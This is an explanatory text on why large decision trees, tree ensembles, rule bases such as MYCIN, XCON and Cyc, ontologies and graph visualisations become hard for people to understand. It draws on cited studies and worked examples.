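A tree can also be large when the data contains no noise and the program makes no mistakes. Suppose a bank opens an account for anyone who brings one of *k* pairs of documents, such as a passport and a utility bill, or a driving licence and a payslip. In logical notation, the condition is (x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄) or ..., and each pair takes one rule.

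A tree that goes through the pairs in order first asks for the passport. If the customer has no passport, it moves on to the second pair. If there is a passport but no utility bill, it also moves on to the second pair, but from a different place. Since branches of a tree never rejoin, everything that deals with the remaining pairs has to appear twice. If L(k) is the number of leaves for *k* pairs, then

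L(k) = 2L(k − 1) + 1, with L(0) = 1.

The added 1 is the leaf that accepts a customer with both documents of the first pair. L(0) is 1 because the only leaf left when there are no more pairs to try is a refusal. The formula gives 3 leaves for one pair, 7 for two, 15 for three and 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 for k pairs.

| Pairs | Rules | Leaves when testing pairs in order | Fewest leaves any tree could have, at least | Longest path |
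| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 63 | 32 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 2,047 | 1,024 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 2,097,151 | 1,048,576 | 40 |

No order of testing the documents can bring the number of leaves below 2ᵏ. There are 2ᵏ ways for a customer to bring exactly one document from each pair, and the bank must refuse them all. Suppose two of these customers reached the same leaf, although one brought the passport and the other the utility bill. Their shared path can't have tested for either document, because the answers would have separated them. A third customer who brought both, and otherwise had the same documents as the first, would then reach the same leaf and be wrongly refused. So each of the 2ᵏ combinations needs its own leaf.

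*Learning DNF by Decision Trees* (Pagallo, 1989) named this the replication problem. With ten pairs, the tests for the tenth pair appear in 512 places. A reader has to recognise that the 512 copies are the same, and anyone who changes the tenth rule has to change every copy.

Repetition also makes the tree harder to learn, because the program must learn each copy from its own share of the data. If customers are equally likely to have or lack each document, independently of the others, only about 7.5% of them get past the first nine pairs without being accepted. Out of 10,000 customers, that leaves about 750 for learning the tenth rule, spread over 512 copies. Pagallo points out that with so few cases for each copy, the program is likely to choose the wrong test or stop too early.

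The repetition disappears if one test can check a whole pair. The tree for ten pairs then has ten tests and 11 leaves. Pagallo's program, FRINGE, grows a tree, looks for combinations of tests near its leaves, and adds each combination to the single tests available for the next tree. On an artificial problem with ten rules, its final tree had exactly ten tests. On real data about mushrooms and thyroid disease, ordinary trees were already very accurate, and FRINGE's main advantage was that its trees were more concise.

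In *Exploring the Decision Forest*, Murphy and Pazzani (1994) built every tree that fitted a small sample of data. Their main example combined two rules, one with three conditions and one with two, and the smallest correct tree for it has eight tests. When the sample contained 20 of the 32 possible cases, an average of 377 trees with eight tests fitted it, compared with about 5,069 trees with 13 tests. A program that doesn't favour small trees can therefore easily end up with a large one.

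Murphy and Pazzani also found that the smallest trees that fitted the sample were often less accurate on new cases than slightly larger ones. In their main example, no tree with fewer than eight tests could be correct on every case, even if it fitted the sample perfectly. But when they picked two fitting trees of different sizes at random, the smaller was more likely to be more accurate. Preferring small trees is therefore a sensible rule of thumb, although the smallest tree that fits may leave out part of the real pattern.

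### A light with many switches

For some tasks, even the best tree has to test every input on every path. One example is a hall light with several switches, where flipping any switch turns the light on if it was off and off if it was on. The light is on when an odd number of switches are up. Mathematicians call this rule the parity function.

Flipping any one switch changes the answer, so every path must test every switch, and a tree for *n* switches needs 2ⁿ leaves. With five switches, the tree has 31 tests, the most that any tree over five yes-or-no inputs can require. With 20 switches, it has over a million leaves.

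Greedy splitting also doesn't help a program find this tree. Knowing the position of one switch leaves the light as likely to be on as off, so every first test looks equally useless. Pagallo, drawing on earlier work with David Haussler, gives this as the reason tree-learning programs struggle with parity. FRINGE found an exact answer for four inputs, but with five it did little better than an ordinary tree.

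If-then rules don't solve the problem either. Each rule that turns the light on has to specify the position of every switch, so 20 switches require 524,288 rules, although a person can describe the whole function in one sentence. Real tasks are rarely as awkward as parity, but everyday counting can also produce an enormous tree, as in the committee vote, which needed at least 705,432 leaves.

### Adding trees together

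A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in its training data, so people often combine many trees to get more accurate predictions. A *random forest* grows each tree on a different random sample of the cases, considers only a random subset of the inputs at each split, and combines the trees' outputs by majority vote or averaging. Boosting grows trees one after another, training each new tree to correct the errors left by the earlier ones.

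*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* reports that Leo Breiman, who introduced random forests, graded them "A+" as predictors and "F" on interpretability. The trees in a forest are usually numerous and deep, which makes the paths behind a prediction hard for people to understand, according to *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026). But a combination of trees can be unreadable even if each tree is tiny.

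A person can combine two decision trees into one by attaching a copy of the second to every leaf of the first. If each tree has eight leaves, the combined tree has up to 64, and each leaf holds the sum of two outputs. Ten trees of eight leaves each can produce 8¹⁰ combinations, more than a billion. The real number may be much lower because some combinations require contradictory conditions. Even so, anyone who reads the ten trees separately still has to work out how their outputs add up in each case.

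*Model Depth as Panacea and Obfuscator*, an online forum post, argues that the main cause of this difficulty is interaction, where the effect of one input depends on another. It describes a hypothetical ensemble in which every tree tests only one condition. Suppose one such tree adds 10 points to a credit score if income is at least 30,000, and another adds 5 if it is at least 50,000. Together they add 0, 10 or 15 points, depending on income. However many of these trees there are, a reader can merge them into one graph per input, which makes the ensemble an additive model. A tree that tests income and then missed payments doesn't fit into either input's graph.

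Some interactions exist only because the model adds effects that really multiply. In the post's example, a small red gemstone costs $100, a small blue one $200, a big red one $300 and a big blue one $600. A model that adds effects needs an extra $200 for stones that are both big and blue, while one that multiplies them needs only the facts that blue doubles the price and big triples it. The post uses artificial data, so it shows that people could sometimes replace deep trees with simpler models, but not how often this works in practice.

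Ensembles are also hard for computers to explain. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that computing explanations of an ensemble's answers is intractable even when every member is of a fixed small size. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the unproved but widely held conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient method for finding them. The task remains tractable for an ensemble of only a few decision trees, but may not be for one of only a few linear models. For trees, then, the number of members matters more than making each one small. These are worst-case results, so a particular large ensemble may still be easy to explain.

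### A neural network written as a tree

Some neural networks can be turned into decision trees without changing a single answer. A common type of unit in these networks, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, computes a weighted sum of its inputs. It passes the sum on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Such a unit is piecewise linear, meaning that its response consists of straight segments. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, extending earlier work on ReLU networks, showed how to convert any network of piecewise linear units:

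1. Test whether the weighted sum in each unit of the first layer is positive.
2. Use the answers to replace each unit with its sum or with zero. The sums in the second layer then become weighted sums of the original inputs.
3. Test those sums in the same way, and continue through the remaining layers.
4. When no units are left to test, put the formula that remains, a weighted sum of the inputs, at the leaf.

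Converting a ReLU network into a decision tree adds one test to every path for each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output), so a network with *n* hidden units becomes a tree with up to 2ⁿ leaves.

For a very small network, the tree can be easier to understand than the network itself. Aytekin trained a network with four hidden units to compute the squares of numbers between −2.5 and 2.5. Its tree has 16 leaves, but no input can reach many of them, since a number below −1.16 can't also be above 0.32. Removing the redundant parts leaves five leaves, each with a straight-line formula for its own range of numbers.

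The ranges are not symmetric around zero, so a reader can see that the network hasn't learned that a number and its negative have the same square. The formula for numbers below −1.16 is −3.67*x* − 3.22. At −2 it gives 4.12, close to the correct 4, but at −5, far outside the training range, it gives about 15 instead of 25.

This approach becomes impractical as networks grow. A first layer of 64 units alone produces up to 2⁶⁴ branches, or about 18 quintillion. Aytekin suggests also removing branches that no training case reaches, which keeps the number of leaves below the number of cases. The tree then has no answer for a new input that belongs on a missing branch. Aytekin proposes treating such inputs as invalid where the application allows it. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) likewise makes the conversion feasible by building only the branches that observed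 data reach. If a unit's response is a smooth curve instead of straight segments, an exact tree has infinitely many branches.

Networks avoid this growth because their branches share the same weights. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) showed that *M* units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. Writing out that tree means repeating what the network stores once, much as the bank's tree had to repeat the rule for its tenth pair of documents.

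The individual tests can be unreadable too. In the loan tree, each test concerns one named fact, such as income. In a converted network, a test may combine every input. In one of Aytekin's examples, which has only two inputs, a typical test is whether −0.98*x* − 0.49*y* + 0.95 is above zero, which a person can still draw as a line on a graph. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the same kind of test would have 784 weights and usually no meaning that anyone could name, so a person may be unable to understand even the tree's first test.

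## Why large rule bases and ontologies become hard to understand

Large rule bases become hard to understand because rules use each other's conclusions and because their authors leave out information a reader would need. People write most of these rule bases by hand in terms they already use, so they rarely contain meaningless tests, as a tree converted from a neural network may.

### How one rule sets off another

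In a rule-based program, the interpreter selects which rule to apply next. In *forward chaining*, it finds a rule whose conditions match the facts, adds the rule's conclusion to the facts, and repeats this until nothing new follows. The rules about late invoices and arrears put a customer's orders on hold this way.

In *backward chaining*, the interpreter starts with a question, such as whether to hold a customer's orders. It finds the rules that could answer the question and treats their conditions as further questions. If no rule can answer one of these, the program prompts the user for the answer.

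Chaining connects rules that different people may have written years apart. Suppose the finance department adds the rule "if a customer's direct debit fails, the customer is in arrears", because it wants to send these customers a reminder. The older rule about arrears now holds their orders too, even if the debit failed because of a bank error that lasted a day. Each rule made sense to its author, but "in arrears" now has a second meaning, which nobody would notice by reading either rule alone.

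A rule base of 6,200 rules contains about 19.2 million pairs of rules (6,200 × 6,199 / 2). At ten seconds a pair, one person would need about 27 working years to check them all.

Most of those pairs need no checking. Two rules affect each other directly only if one concludes something that the other tests, if both draw conclusions about the same thing, or if both can be ready to run at the same time and one must go first. A rule about late invoices and a rule about cable lengths usually don't affect each other. If each rule's conclusion appeared in the conditions of ten others, there would be 62,000 direct links, or about 0.3% of the pairs. A program can list such links by searching for shared terms.

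Indirect effects are harder to trace. If each of those ten rules feeds ten more, with no overlap, a change to one rule can affect 100 rules in two steps, 1,000 in three and the entire rule base in four. Real chains overlap, and many stop early because some other condition fails. But where they stop depends on the facts of each case, so a reader can't tell from a list of links which rules will act together.

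### What MYCIN's rules left out

MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, used a few hundred rules to advise doctors on treating certain infections. Evaluations had shown that its advice was expert, and it could explain why it asked its questions. William Clancey, a computer scientist at Stanford University, therefore expected its rules to be good material for teaching medical students, and wrote a tutoring program called GUIDON that used them. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) describes why the rules worked much less well for teaching than he had expected.

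MYCIN used backward chaining, and users could ask why it needed a piece of information. In one consultation, it asked whether the patient was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. When the user asked "why" three times in a row, the answers led from weakened defences to a suppressed immune system, then to steroid treatment, then to a rule that steroids make certain bacteria a more likely cause of meningitis.

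MYCIN could answer "why" only by citing the rule that needed a fact. It had no record of why the rule was true or why it asked one question before another.

For example, one MYCIN rule is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could apply the rule correctly without this information. But a doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, for instance when the infection might kill the child. Clancey found that doctors often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed, so asking them did not always supply the missing reasons.

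The order of conditions also carried information that the rules never stated. One of Clancey's examples, slightly reworded, is this:

- If the infection is meningitis,
- and only circumstantial evidence is available,
- and the meningitis is bacterial,
- and the patient is over 17,
- and the patient is an alcoholic,
- then the cause may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

In logic, the order of conditions joined by "and" makes no difference. But MYCIN's interpreter checked them from top to bottom, so their order affected what the program did.

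The conditions about meningitis and bacteria make the program identify the type of infection first, then the type of meningitis, then the particular bacterium. A reader has to infer this diagnostic strategy of working from the general to the specific. MYCIN did not even record that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

The condition about circumstantial evidence means that the laboratory has not found visible organisms in a culture. If the laboratory has found them, a companion rule still uses alcoholism as evidence but gives it less weight. Both rules follow the principle that circumstantial evidence counts for less once there is laboratory evidence. Clancey and Letsinger (1981), in *NEOMYCIN*, report that 40 pairs of MYCIN's rules repeated this principle, which was not stated anywhere in the system.

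One MYCIN rule checks the patient's age only to keep the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. Swapping the rule's last two conditions would leave it logically the same, but the program could then ask that question about a four-year-old.

That leaves alcoholism as the only condition that points to a particular cause. Alcoholics have lower resistance to infection and are more likely to breathe in secretions from the mouth and throat, which can carry bacteria into the lungs. The rule omits this explanation. Its numbers are also less clear than they look because, according to Clancey, the numbers in MYCIN's causal rules generally combined how likely a cause was with how important it was to consider when choosing a treatment.

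MYCIN tried the rules relevant to a question in the order their authors had entered them, which had no medical meaning. A student who wondered why it asked about alcoholism before steroids might look for a medical reason when there was none. The order of conditions within a rule often did reflect a strategy, but the rule base did not show readers which orderings were meaningful.

MYCIN's main problem was therefore missing knowledge. A rule with five conditions is short enough for anyone to read, but the gaps would remain even if it were the only rule in the program. Size makes such gaps harder to repair, because a reader who spots the principle behind one pair of rules still has to find the other 39 pairs. The meanings of terms also drift as authors add rules, as "in arrears" did. In MYCIN, "significance" came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a culture.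 The program could still perform well, but its rules became harder to understand and change. Clancey needed many hours with the original authors to untangle them.

### Writing the strategy out separately

Clancey and Reed Letsinger reorganised and extended MYCIN's knowledge in a new program, NEOMYCIN. It stored separately the kinds of knowledge that the alcoholism rule had combined:

| In the MYCIN rule | In NEOMYCIN |
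| --- | --- |
| Meningitis, then bacterial, then a particular bacterium | A hierarchy of diseases, with general rules for searching it |
| Only circumstantial evidence | Rules for weighing different kinds of evidence |
| Over 17 | A separate screening rule |
| Alcoholism as a sign of *Diplococcus* | A medical rule linking the two |

NEOMYCIN's search strategy consisted of *meta-rules*, which are rules about how to use other rules. One made the program ask a question to distinguish two possible diseases if they develop differently. The rule for pursuing common causes came before the rule for unusual ones, and NEOMYCIN marked that order as deliberate. MYCIN also had some meta-rules, but they referred to particular infections and organisms. NEOMYCIN's applied to any disease, so a tutor could teach each principle once.

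In a sample case, a four-year-old boy had double vision. NEOMYCIN classified this as a neurological sign, added meningitis to its list of possible diagnoses, and asked how long he had shown such signs. The answer, 13 days, was evidence for chronic meningitis and against the acute form. A student could see the purpose of each question, whereas MYCIN's questions seemed to jump at random between possible causes.

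The sample case used a simple version of NEOMYCIN, with only one or two rules for most diagnoses. It shows that people can write a strategy separately from the medical facts, but not that they could read the result at full size. Clancey warned that the method requires experts to classify their own knowledge, which may take considerable help. A student needs the underlying theory to make sense of a new rule, but would be slow at ordinary diagnosis if they always reasoned from it, so one set of rules may not work well for both teaching and diagnosis.

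### 6,200 rules, half of them changing each year

MYCIN's gaps became obvious when someone tried to teach from it, whereas XCON's trouble came from the need to keep changing its rules. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, used XCON to check customers' orders and work out how the parts should fit together. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to modify.

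Changing half the rules each year means about 12 changes every working day. Someone who learned the entire rule base in January would find half of it out of date by December, and so would lose much of the advantage of experience.

XCON used forward chaining, and several rules often matched the facts at once. The interpreter then chose between them by fixed preferences, such as favouring rules that used recent facts or had more conditions. An author could therefore make a rule run first by adding a condition. A later reader would have trouble telling whether that condition was a fact about computers or only controlled the order, just as MYCIN's readers had to work out why a rule included the patient's age.

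The redesign, RIME ("R1's Implicit Made Explicit", after XCON's original name, R1), separated these two kinds of knowledge. Developers divided the work into smaller tasks and each task into standard steps, such as proposing possible actions, rejecting unsuitable ones, choosing one and carrying it out. A rule's place showed when it applied and which other rules it competed with, so developers no longer had to add extra conditions to control the order.

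The number of rules kept growing even after this. In *Expert Systems for Configuration at Digital*, Barker and O'Connor (1989) put the company's configuration knowledge at about 17,500 rules, which form roughly 153 million pairs. There were less than three times as many rules as in 1987, but eight times as many pairs. They estimated the net benefit to Digital at more than $40 million a year. This is the company's own figure, but even a much smaller benefit would show that a rule base can be worth having when nobody can read all of it. RIME made individual changes more manageable, a more modest aim than making all the rules readable.

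### Thirty million assertions

The largest hand-written rule base is probably Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to give computers common sense. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that it had about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms after a century of human labour. According to Yuxi Liu's 2025 essay on Cyc's history, excerpted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), it eventually grew to about 30 million assertions and took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build. Reading every assertion once, at ten seconds each, would take one person more than 40 working years.

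Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, argue that people can nevertheless check Cyc's reasoning. For every argument, Cyc produces a complete list of the steps and the source of each fact and rule. Their example asks whether someone watching their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc can reason roughly as follows:

1. A daughter is one's child, and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter.
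2. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
3. It makes people happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
4. People smile when something makes them happy, so this person is smiling.

A reader can examine every step of the reasoning and object to any that seem weak. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing because an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other. An investigator who sees that step can decide how strong the evidence is.

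The difficulty of this kind of checking depends on path length, so a person may be able to ignore the other 30 million assertions. But Lenat and Marcus write that Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps, and they report no experiment on whether people can follow them. They do describe showing Cyc's reasoning to human experts when Cyc was too slow, and asking how the experts avoided such cumbersome steps. So the experts could evidently follow some of these arguments, although they would have reasoned differently themselves.

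Even a reader who agrees with every step can't be sure of the conclusion, because nearly all of Cyc's rules are only usually true. If each of a hundred steps is independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Cyc therefore collects arguments for and against each answer and generally prefers the more specific ones. In one example, Fred is a Spaniard, which suggests that he speaks Spanish at home, but he lives in Vitoria, where (the example supposes) most people speak Basque. A reader who saw only the first argument would find nothing wrong with it and would not know about the second.

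The missing piece may also be a rule that nobody has written. On the forum Hacker News, an employee of Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, posted the system's reasoning about why a person would dislike touching a light bulb that is on. The reasoning took 23 lines, including the statement that an incandescent bulb is too hot to touch when it is on. Another participant pointed out that a bulb stays hot for a while after someone switches it off. None of the 23 lines covers this, although each line is clear.

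Lenat and Marcus also give an example of how little people can learn about the whole system from such traces. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first saw the search for correct inferences as the main problem. A general theorem prover could in principle handle everything in Cyc's logical language, but very slowly. Cyc's developers therefore added specialised reasoners, eventually more than 1,100, and kept the theorem prover as a last resort. They then noticed that it had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and found that this had been happening for decades. When they turned it off, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. A trace shows how Cyc reached an answer, so a component that never produced one would not appear in any trace.

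A former employee, posting as catpolice in the Hacker News discussion, gave a less flattering account of how well the staff understood Cyc. They said that programmers under deadline pressure often wrote special-purpose code to produce answers that Lenat believed Cyc had derived from general principles. They also recalled spending whole days looking through duplicate systems, written up to 20 years apart, with no indication of which still worked. This is one person's anonymous recollection, and much of it concerns the program code rather than the assertions. Outsiders can't easily check it because Cyc is a closed system. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's closed nature may also explain why it had little influence on other AI research.

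Cyc's staff could inspect the reasoning behind a particular answer and still be wrong about how the system usually worked, which is consistent with the difference between path length and total size. They limited some interactions between assertions by dividing them into contexts called microtheories, but nobody has published a test of how well people understood the whole system.

### Conclusions that nobody wrote

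Ontologies present the same difficulty, even though their statements are meant to hold without exception and the order of their axioms doesn't matter. A program called a reasoner works out what follows from the axioms. Most of the conclusions are useful, but some surprise the people who wrote the axioms.

SNOMED CT, an ontology of medical terms for use in health records, has more than 350,000 concepts. Baader and Peñaloza (2007), in *Axiom Pinpointing in General Tableaux*, gave the example of a version that classified the amputation of a finger as an amputation of the arm. In simplified form, such an error can arise from four axioms:

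1. An amputation of a finger is an amputation whose site is a finger structure.
2. Every finger structure is a hand structure.
3. Every hand structure is an arm structure.
4. Every amputation whose site is an arm structure is an amputation of the arm.

Here "arm structure" means the arm or any part of it, so the second and third axioms are correct. The fourth is wrong because it should refer to the entire arm. Each axiom looks reasonable on its own, and finding these four by hand among hundreds of thousands would be very difficult.

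A *justification* is a set of axioms that together imply a conclusion, but no longer imply it if any one of them is removed. The four axioms above are a justification for the mistake about fingers. Another justification for the same conclusion may have fewer axioms. Programs can find justifications automatically.

Suppose another author had also written that every finger structure is an arm structure. That axiom could replace the second and third, giving another justification with only three axioms. Deleting the second axiom would then leave the error in place. To remove an unwanted conclusion, an editor has to break every justification for it, here by correcting the fourth axiom, which both justifications share.

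The number of justifications can grow very quickly. Suppose a conclusion depends on a chain of ten links, and each link has its own two axioms, either of which can supply it. The conclusion then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 justifications, built from only 20 axioms. Deleting one axiom still leaves 512 of them. Deleting both axioms for the same link breaks them all, but this is hard to see from a list of 1,024 justifications.

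Even a single short justification can be hard to understand. Horridge, Bail and colleagues (2011), in *The Cognitive Complexity of OWL Justifications*, studied this for OWL, a standard language for ontologies. One of their examples comes from an ontology about films. Slightly shortened, it says:

1. No person is a film.
2. Everything R-rated is a film.
3. A thing is R-rated if it has a thriller script, or if all its violence levels are high.
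4. Anything that has a violence level is a film.

The axioms therefore imply that there can be no people. If a person, Ann, has a violence level, the fourth axiom makes her a film. If she has none, then all her violence levels are high, because in logic any statement about "all" members of an empty group is true. That makes her R-rated, and so also a film. But no person is a film, so Ann can't exist.

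Whoever wrote the third axiom presumably meant things that have at least one violence level. A reader who understands "all" in that everyday sense will not see why the conclusion follows, even after studying the four axioms. Some lay readers in Fürnkranz's experiments similarly misread "and".

Horridge and his colleagues devised a score for how hard a justification should be to understand, based on the number and kinds of axioms and on traps such as the one about "all". They showed justifications to computer science students who had taken a course on OWL and asked whether the conclusion followed. The students generally made more mistakes on justifications with higher difficulty scores, although the score was inaccurate for some. The students were given the relevant axioms, so they didn't have to search for them. Someone repairing a real ontology would also have to decide which axiom was wrong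 and whether changing it would remove conclusions that other people relied on.

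## Why large graphs and Bayesian networks become hard to read

A graph shows the connections that a reader of a rule base has to work out. This makes the structure of a small graph easy to see, but in a large one the lines overlap and become hard to follow. Bayesian networks are harder still to read because their answers also depend on probability tables that don't appear in the drawing. A reader can therefore see the whole structure and still not understand how a piece of evidence changes an answer.

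### Why drawings turn into hairballs

People usually draw a graph as a node-link diagram, with a dot for each node and a line for each link. Ten nodes allow at most 45 links, while 100 nodes allow 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950. Most real graphs have far fewer links than the maximum, but their lines still cross. *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective* (Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows a graph with only 25 nodes and 50 links whose lines cross 57 times.

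One study tested how large a graph can get before people can no longer follow it. The 22 participants, all with a background in computer science, looked for the shortest path between two highlighted nodes in each of 42 graphs and reported how many nodes were on the path. The graphs had 25 to 175 nodes. Participants could answer "unsure", but they could not move or highlight anything.

| Links per node | Smallest size at which most answers were wrong or "unsure" | Links at that size |
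| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 nodes | 200 |
| 4 | 75 nodes | 300 |
| 6 | 50 nodes | 300 |

With six links per node and 75 or more nodes, participants gave the right answer about one time in six, no better than guessing.

The researchers also measured pupil size and brain activity as signs of mental effort. Most of these measures rose as the graphs became harder, then fell for the hardest ones, probably because participants had given up. On the densest graphs, participants took no longer over large graphs than over small ones, partly because they soon chose "unsure". Short response times can therefore make an unreadable diagram seem easy.

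The number of nodes, links or crossings in the whole drawing predicted difficulty much better than the length or straightness of the path. In Piltaver's experiments with decision trees, path length mattered more than total size. The difference makes sense because a reader of a tree can see from each test which branch to take, while someone looking for a path through a graph also has to explore wrong turns. The graph's total size can therefore make even a question about a single path difficult.

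An earlier experiment by Colin Ware and colleagues found that the length and straightness of the path mattered most. Its graphs had 42 nodes and few crossings, and 93% of the answers were correct. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suspect that Ware's participants found the path quickly, before the rest of the graph could distract them.

The limits in the table apply to one task and one node layout, and software that highlights a node's links would probably raise them. *Exploring the Limits of Complexity* (2018), a survey of experiments on graph reading, found that researchers rarely test directly how large a graph people can read. Virtual reality gives a graph more room, but *Visual Network Analysis in Immersive Environments* (2025) found that only one of 59 studies examined how large a graph could get before people could no longer analyse it.

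### Drawing a table instead

A matrix avoids crossings by showing each link as a filled cell in a grid that has a row and a column for every node.

*A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) tested how well people read random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes, shown as node-link diagrams and as matrices. The densest graph had 3,600 links. Participants estimated the number of nodes and links, looked for the best-connected node and for a node with a given name, and checked whether two nodes had a direct link, a common neighbour or a path between them. Above 20 nodes, people did better with matrices on most of the seven tasks. Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola published a fuller analysis in 2005.

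The exception was following a path, which is easier in a node-link diagram because the reader can follow a line. In a matrix, the reader has to find a filled cell in one node's row, read the name of its column, find the row with that name, and repeat this for each step.

Accounts of the experiment differ on whether node-link diagrams were still better for path finding in the largest graphs. The 2004 abstract reports that they were better at every size, and Fekete (2014), in *Matrix-Based Visualization of Graphs*, also gives path finding as an exception to the better results for matrices. But *Developing and evaluating quilts for the depiction of large layered graphs*, first published in 2011, says the advantage disappeared at 100 nodes. Okoe and Jianu, in *Ecological Validity in Quantitative User Studies*, report that matrices did better on all seven tasks for large, dense graphs. Path finding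 in a matrix is very difficult at any density, so if matrices did do better on that task, the result would mainly show how hard the node-link diagrams had become to read.

Okoe and Jianu suspected that the original experiment was unfair to node-link diagrams, because most programs for viewing them let users drag a node aside to see where its lines end. They repeated two of the tasks with 90 online workers and a real network of 100 books. This time people found both direct links and common neighbours more accurately with node-link diagrams than with matrices. Okoe and Jianu attribute the reversal mainly to dragging, but they also changed the data and the order of the matrix, so we can't tell from the experiment how much dragging contributed.

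Of two later studies with more participants, one favoured node-link diagrams overall, and the other found that the better format depended on the task:

- Ren, Marusich and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Node-Link and Matrix Visualizations of Networks*, tested 600 people on social networks of 20 and 50 people. Node-link diagrams were faster and more accurate to use, but their advantage was smaller in the larger network. People who used a matrix started slowly and steadily caught up with practice.
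- Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov (2018), in *Node-link or Adjacency Matrices*, tested 864 people on a network of 258 cooking ingredients and one of 332 airports. In ten comparisons on questions about connections, node-link diagrams gave more accurate answers in five and less accurate ones in three. Matrices did better in two of four tasks about groups of nodes.

The best format therefore depends on the question as well as the size of the graph. A matrix might suit someone checking whether two airports have a direct flight, but someone planning a route with two changes needs a different format.

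The order of a matrix's rows also affects what a reader can see in it. Alphabetical order makes any name quick to find but scatters groups of connected nodes across the page. Placing similar nodes together makes the groups visible as dark blocks, but names become harder to find. 100 nodes can be ordered in 100! ways, and Fekete notes that there is no agreed measure of which is best. Screen space is also limited. The matrix for 1,000 nodes has a million cells, and each row would be about one pixel high on an ordinary monitor.

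Some designs combine matrices with node-link diagrams. MatLink draws links along the border of a matrix and highlights paths as the pointer moves. In an experiment with small and medium-sized graphs, it had significant advantages on most tasks, especially those involving paths. NodeTrix draws each dense group as a small matrix and connects the groups with lines.

### Grouping, bundling and showing one neighbourhood

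Other remedies keep the node-link diagram and simplify it. In each case the reader loses some information, or may see something that isn't there.

One way to make a large graph easier to read is to put related nodes in a box. Ueno, Natsukawa and Koyamada (2026), in *Do Boxes Affect Exploration Behavior and Performance in Group-in-a-box Layouts?*, asked 27 people which of seven groups had the most internal links. The graphs had 185 nodes, and boxes with more nodes were larger. The boxes helped when the largest one also had the most internal links, and misled people when it didn't. Eye tracking suggested that participants looked at the links and paid little attention to the boxes, so the boxes may have influenced them without their noticing.

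A program can go further and replace each group with a single node. The picture becomes much smaller, but it can show routes that don't exist. Suppose Ann in sales works with Bob in finance, and Carol in finance works with Dev in legal. A graph of departments shows a route from sales to legal through finance, even if Bob and Carol have never spoken.

*Edge bundling* merges lines that run in roughly the same direction. Suppose an airline flies from Oslo to Rome and from Bergen to Naples. If the two lines are merged for most of the way, a reader can't tell whether there is also a flight from Oslo to Naples. In *How Do People Perceive Bundling?*, Wallinger, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) studied how people with technical expertise, but no knowledge of bundling, interpret such pictures, and confirmed that some bundling methods create false connections of this kind.

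*Edge-Path Bundling* (2021) presents a method that bends a long line only along a path that other links already form. On a flight map, it therefore never merges two unrelated flights. It also creates no bundles in a random graph, where other methods can produce meaningless patterns. But if it draws a direct flight from Oslo to Rome along the lines from Oslo to Munich and Munich to Rome, a reader may be unable to tell whether passengers have to change planes.

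The simplest remedy is to show one node and its neighbours, which researchers call an *ego network*. Ehlers (2024) describes this as a simple but powerful way to reduce visual complexity and gives fraud detection as one use. An investigator can start with one suspicious account and see every account that has sent it money.

The picture grows quickly as the investigator looks further. If every account has links to 20 others, one step shows 21 accounts and two steps can show 401, well beyond the sizes at which Yoghourdjian's participants were mostly wrong or unsure. Stopping after one step hides any money that returns by a longer route. *Surrounded by Friends* (2026) compared four ways of arranging an ego network around a viewer in virtual reality, but it used only modestly sized, unchanging networks, so its results may not apply to larger or denser ones.

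### Knowledge graphs

A *knowledge graph* stores facts as labelled links, such as "Marie Curie – born in – Warsaw". Wikidata, the public knowledge graph that supplies data to Wikipedia, has more than 100 million items. People chose the names of its nodes and links, so the individual facts are readable, but a drawing of the whole graph would be useless.

Wikidata therefore shows each item on its own page, as a list of statements. Marie Curie's page gives her birthplace, Warsaw, but the page for Warsaw doesn't list the people born there, because Wikidata stores a birthplace with the person. To find them, a reader has to run a search or write a query. Showing every incoming link would often be impractical, since more than ten million items link to "human".

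Li, Appleby and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Graphs in Practice*, interviewed 19 people who work with knowledge graphs at eight organisations. Nine of them complained that node-link diagrams quickly turn into "hairballs". At one health company, developers put a lot of work into an interactive graph, but it looked like a ball of yarn to its users. They preferred a table. Another interviewee said that people stop trusting results once the graph on screen reaches a certain complexity.

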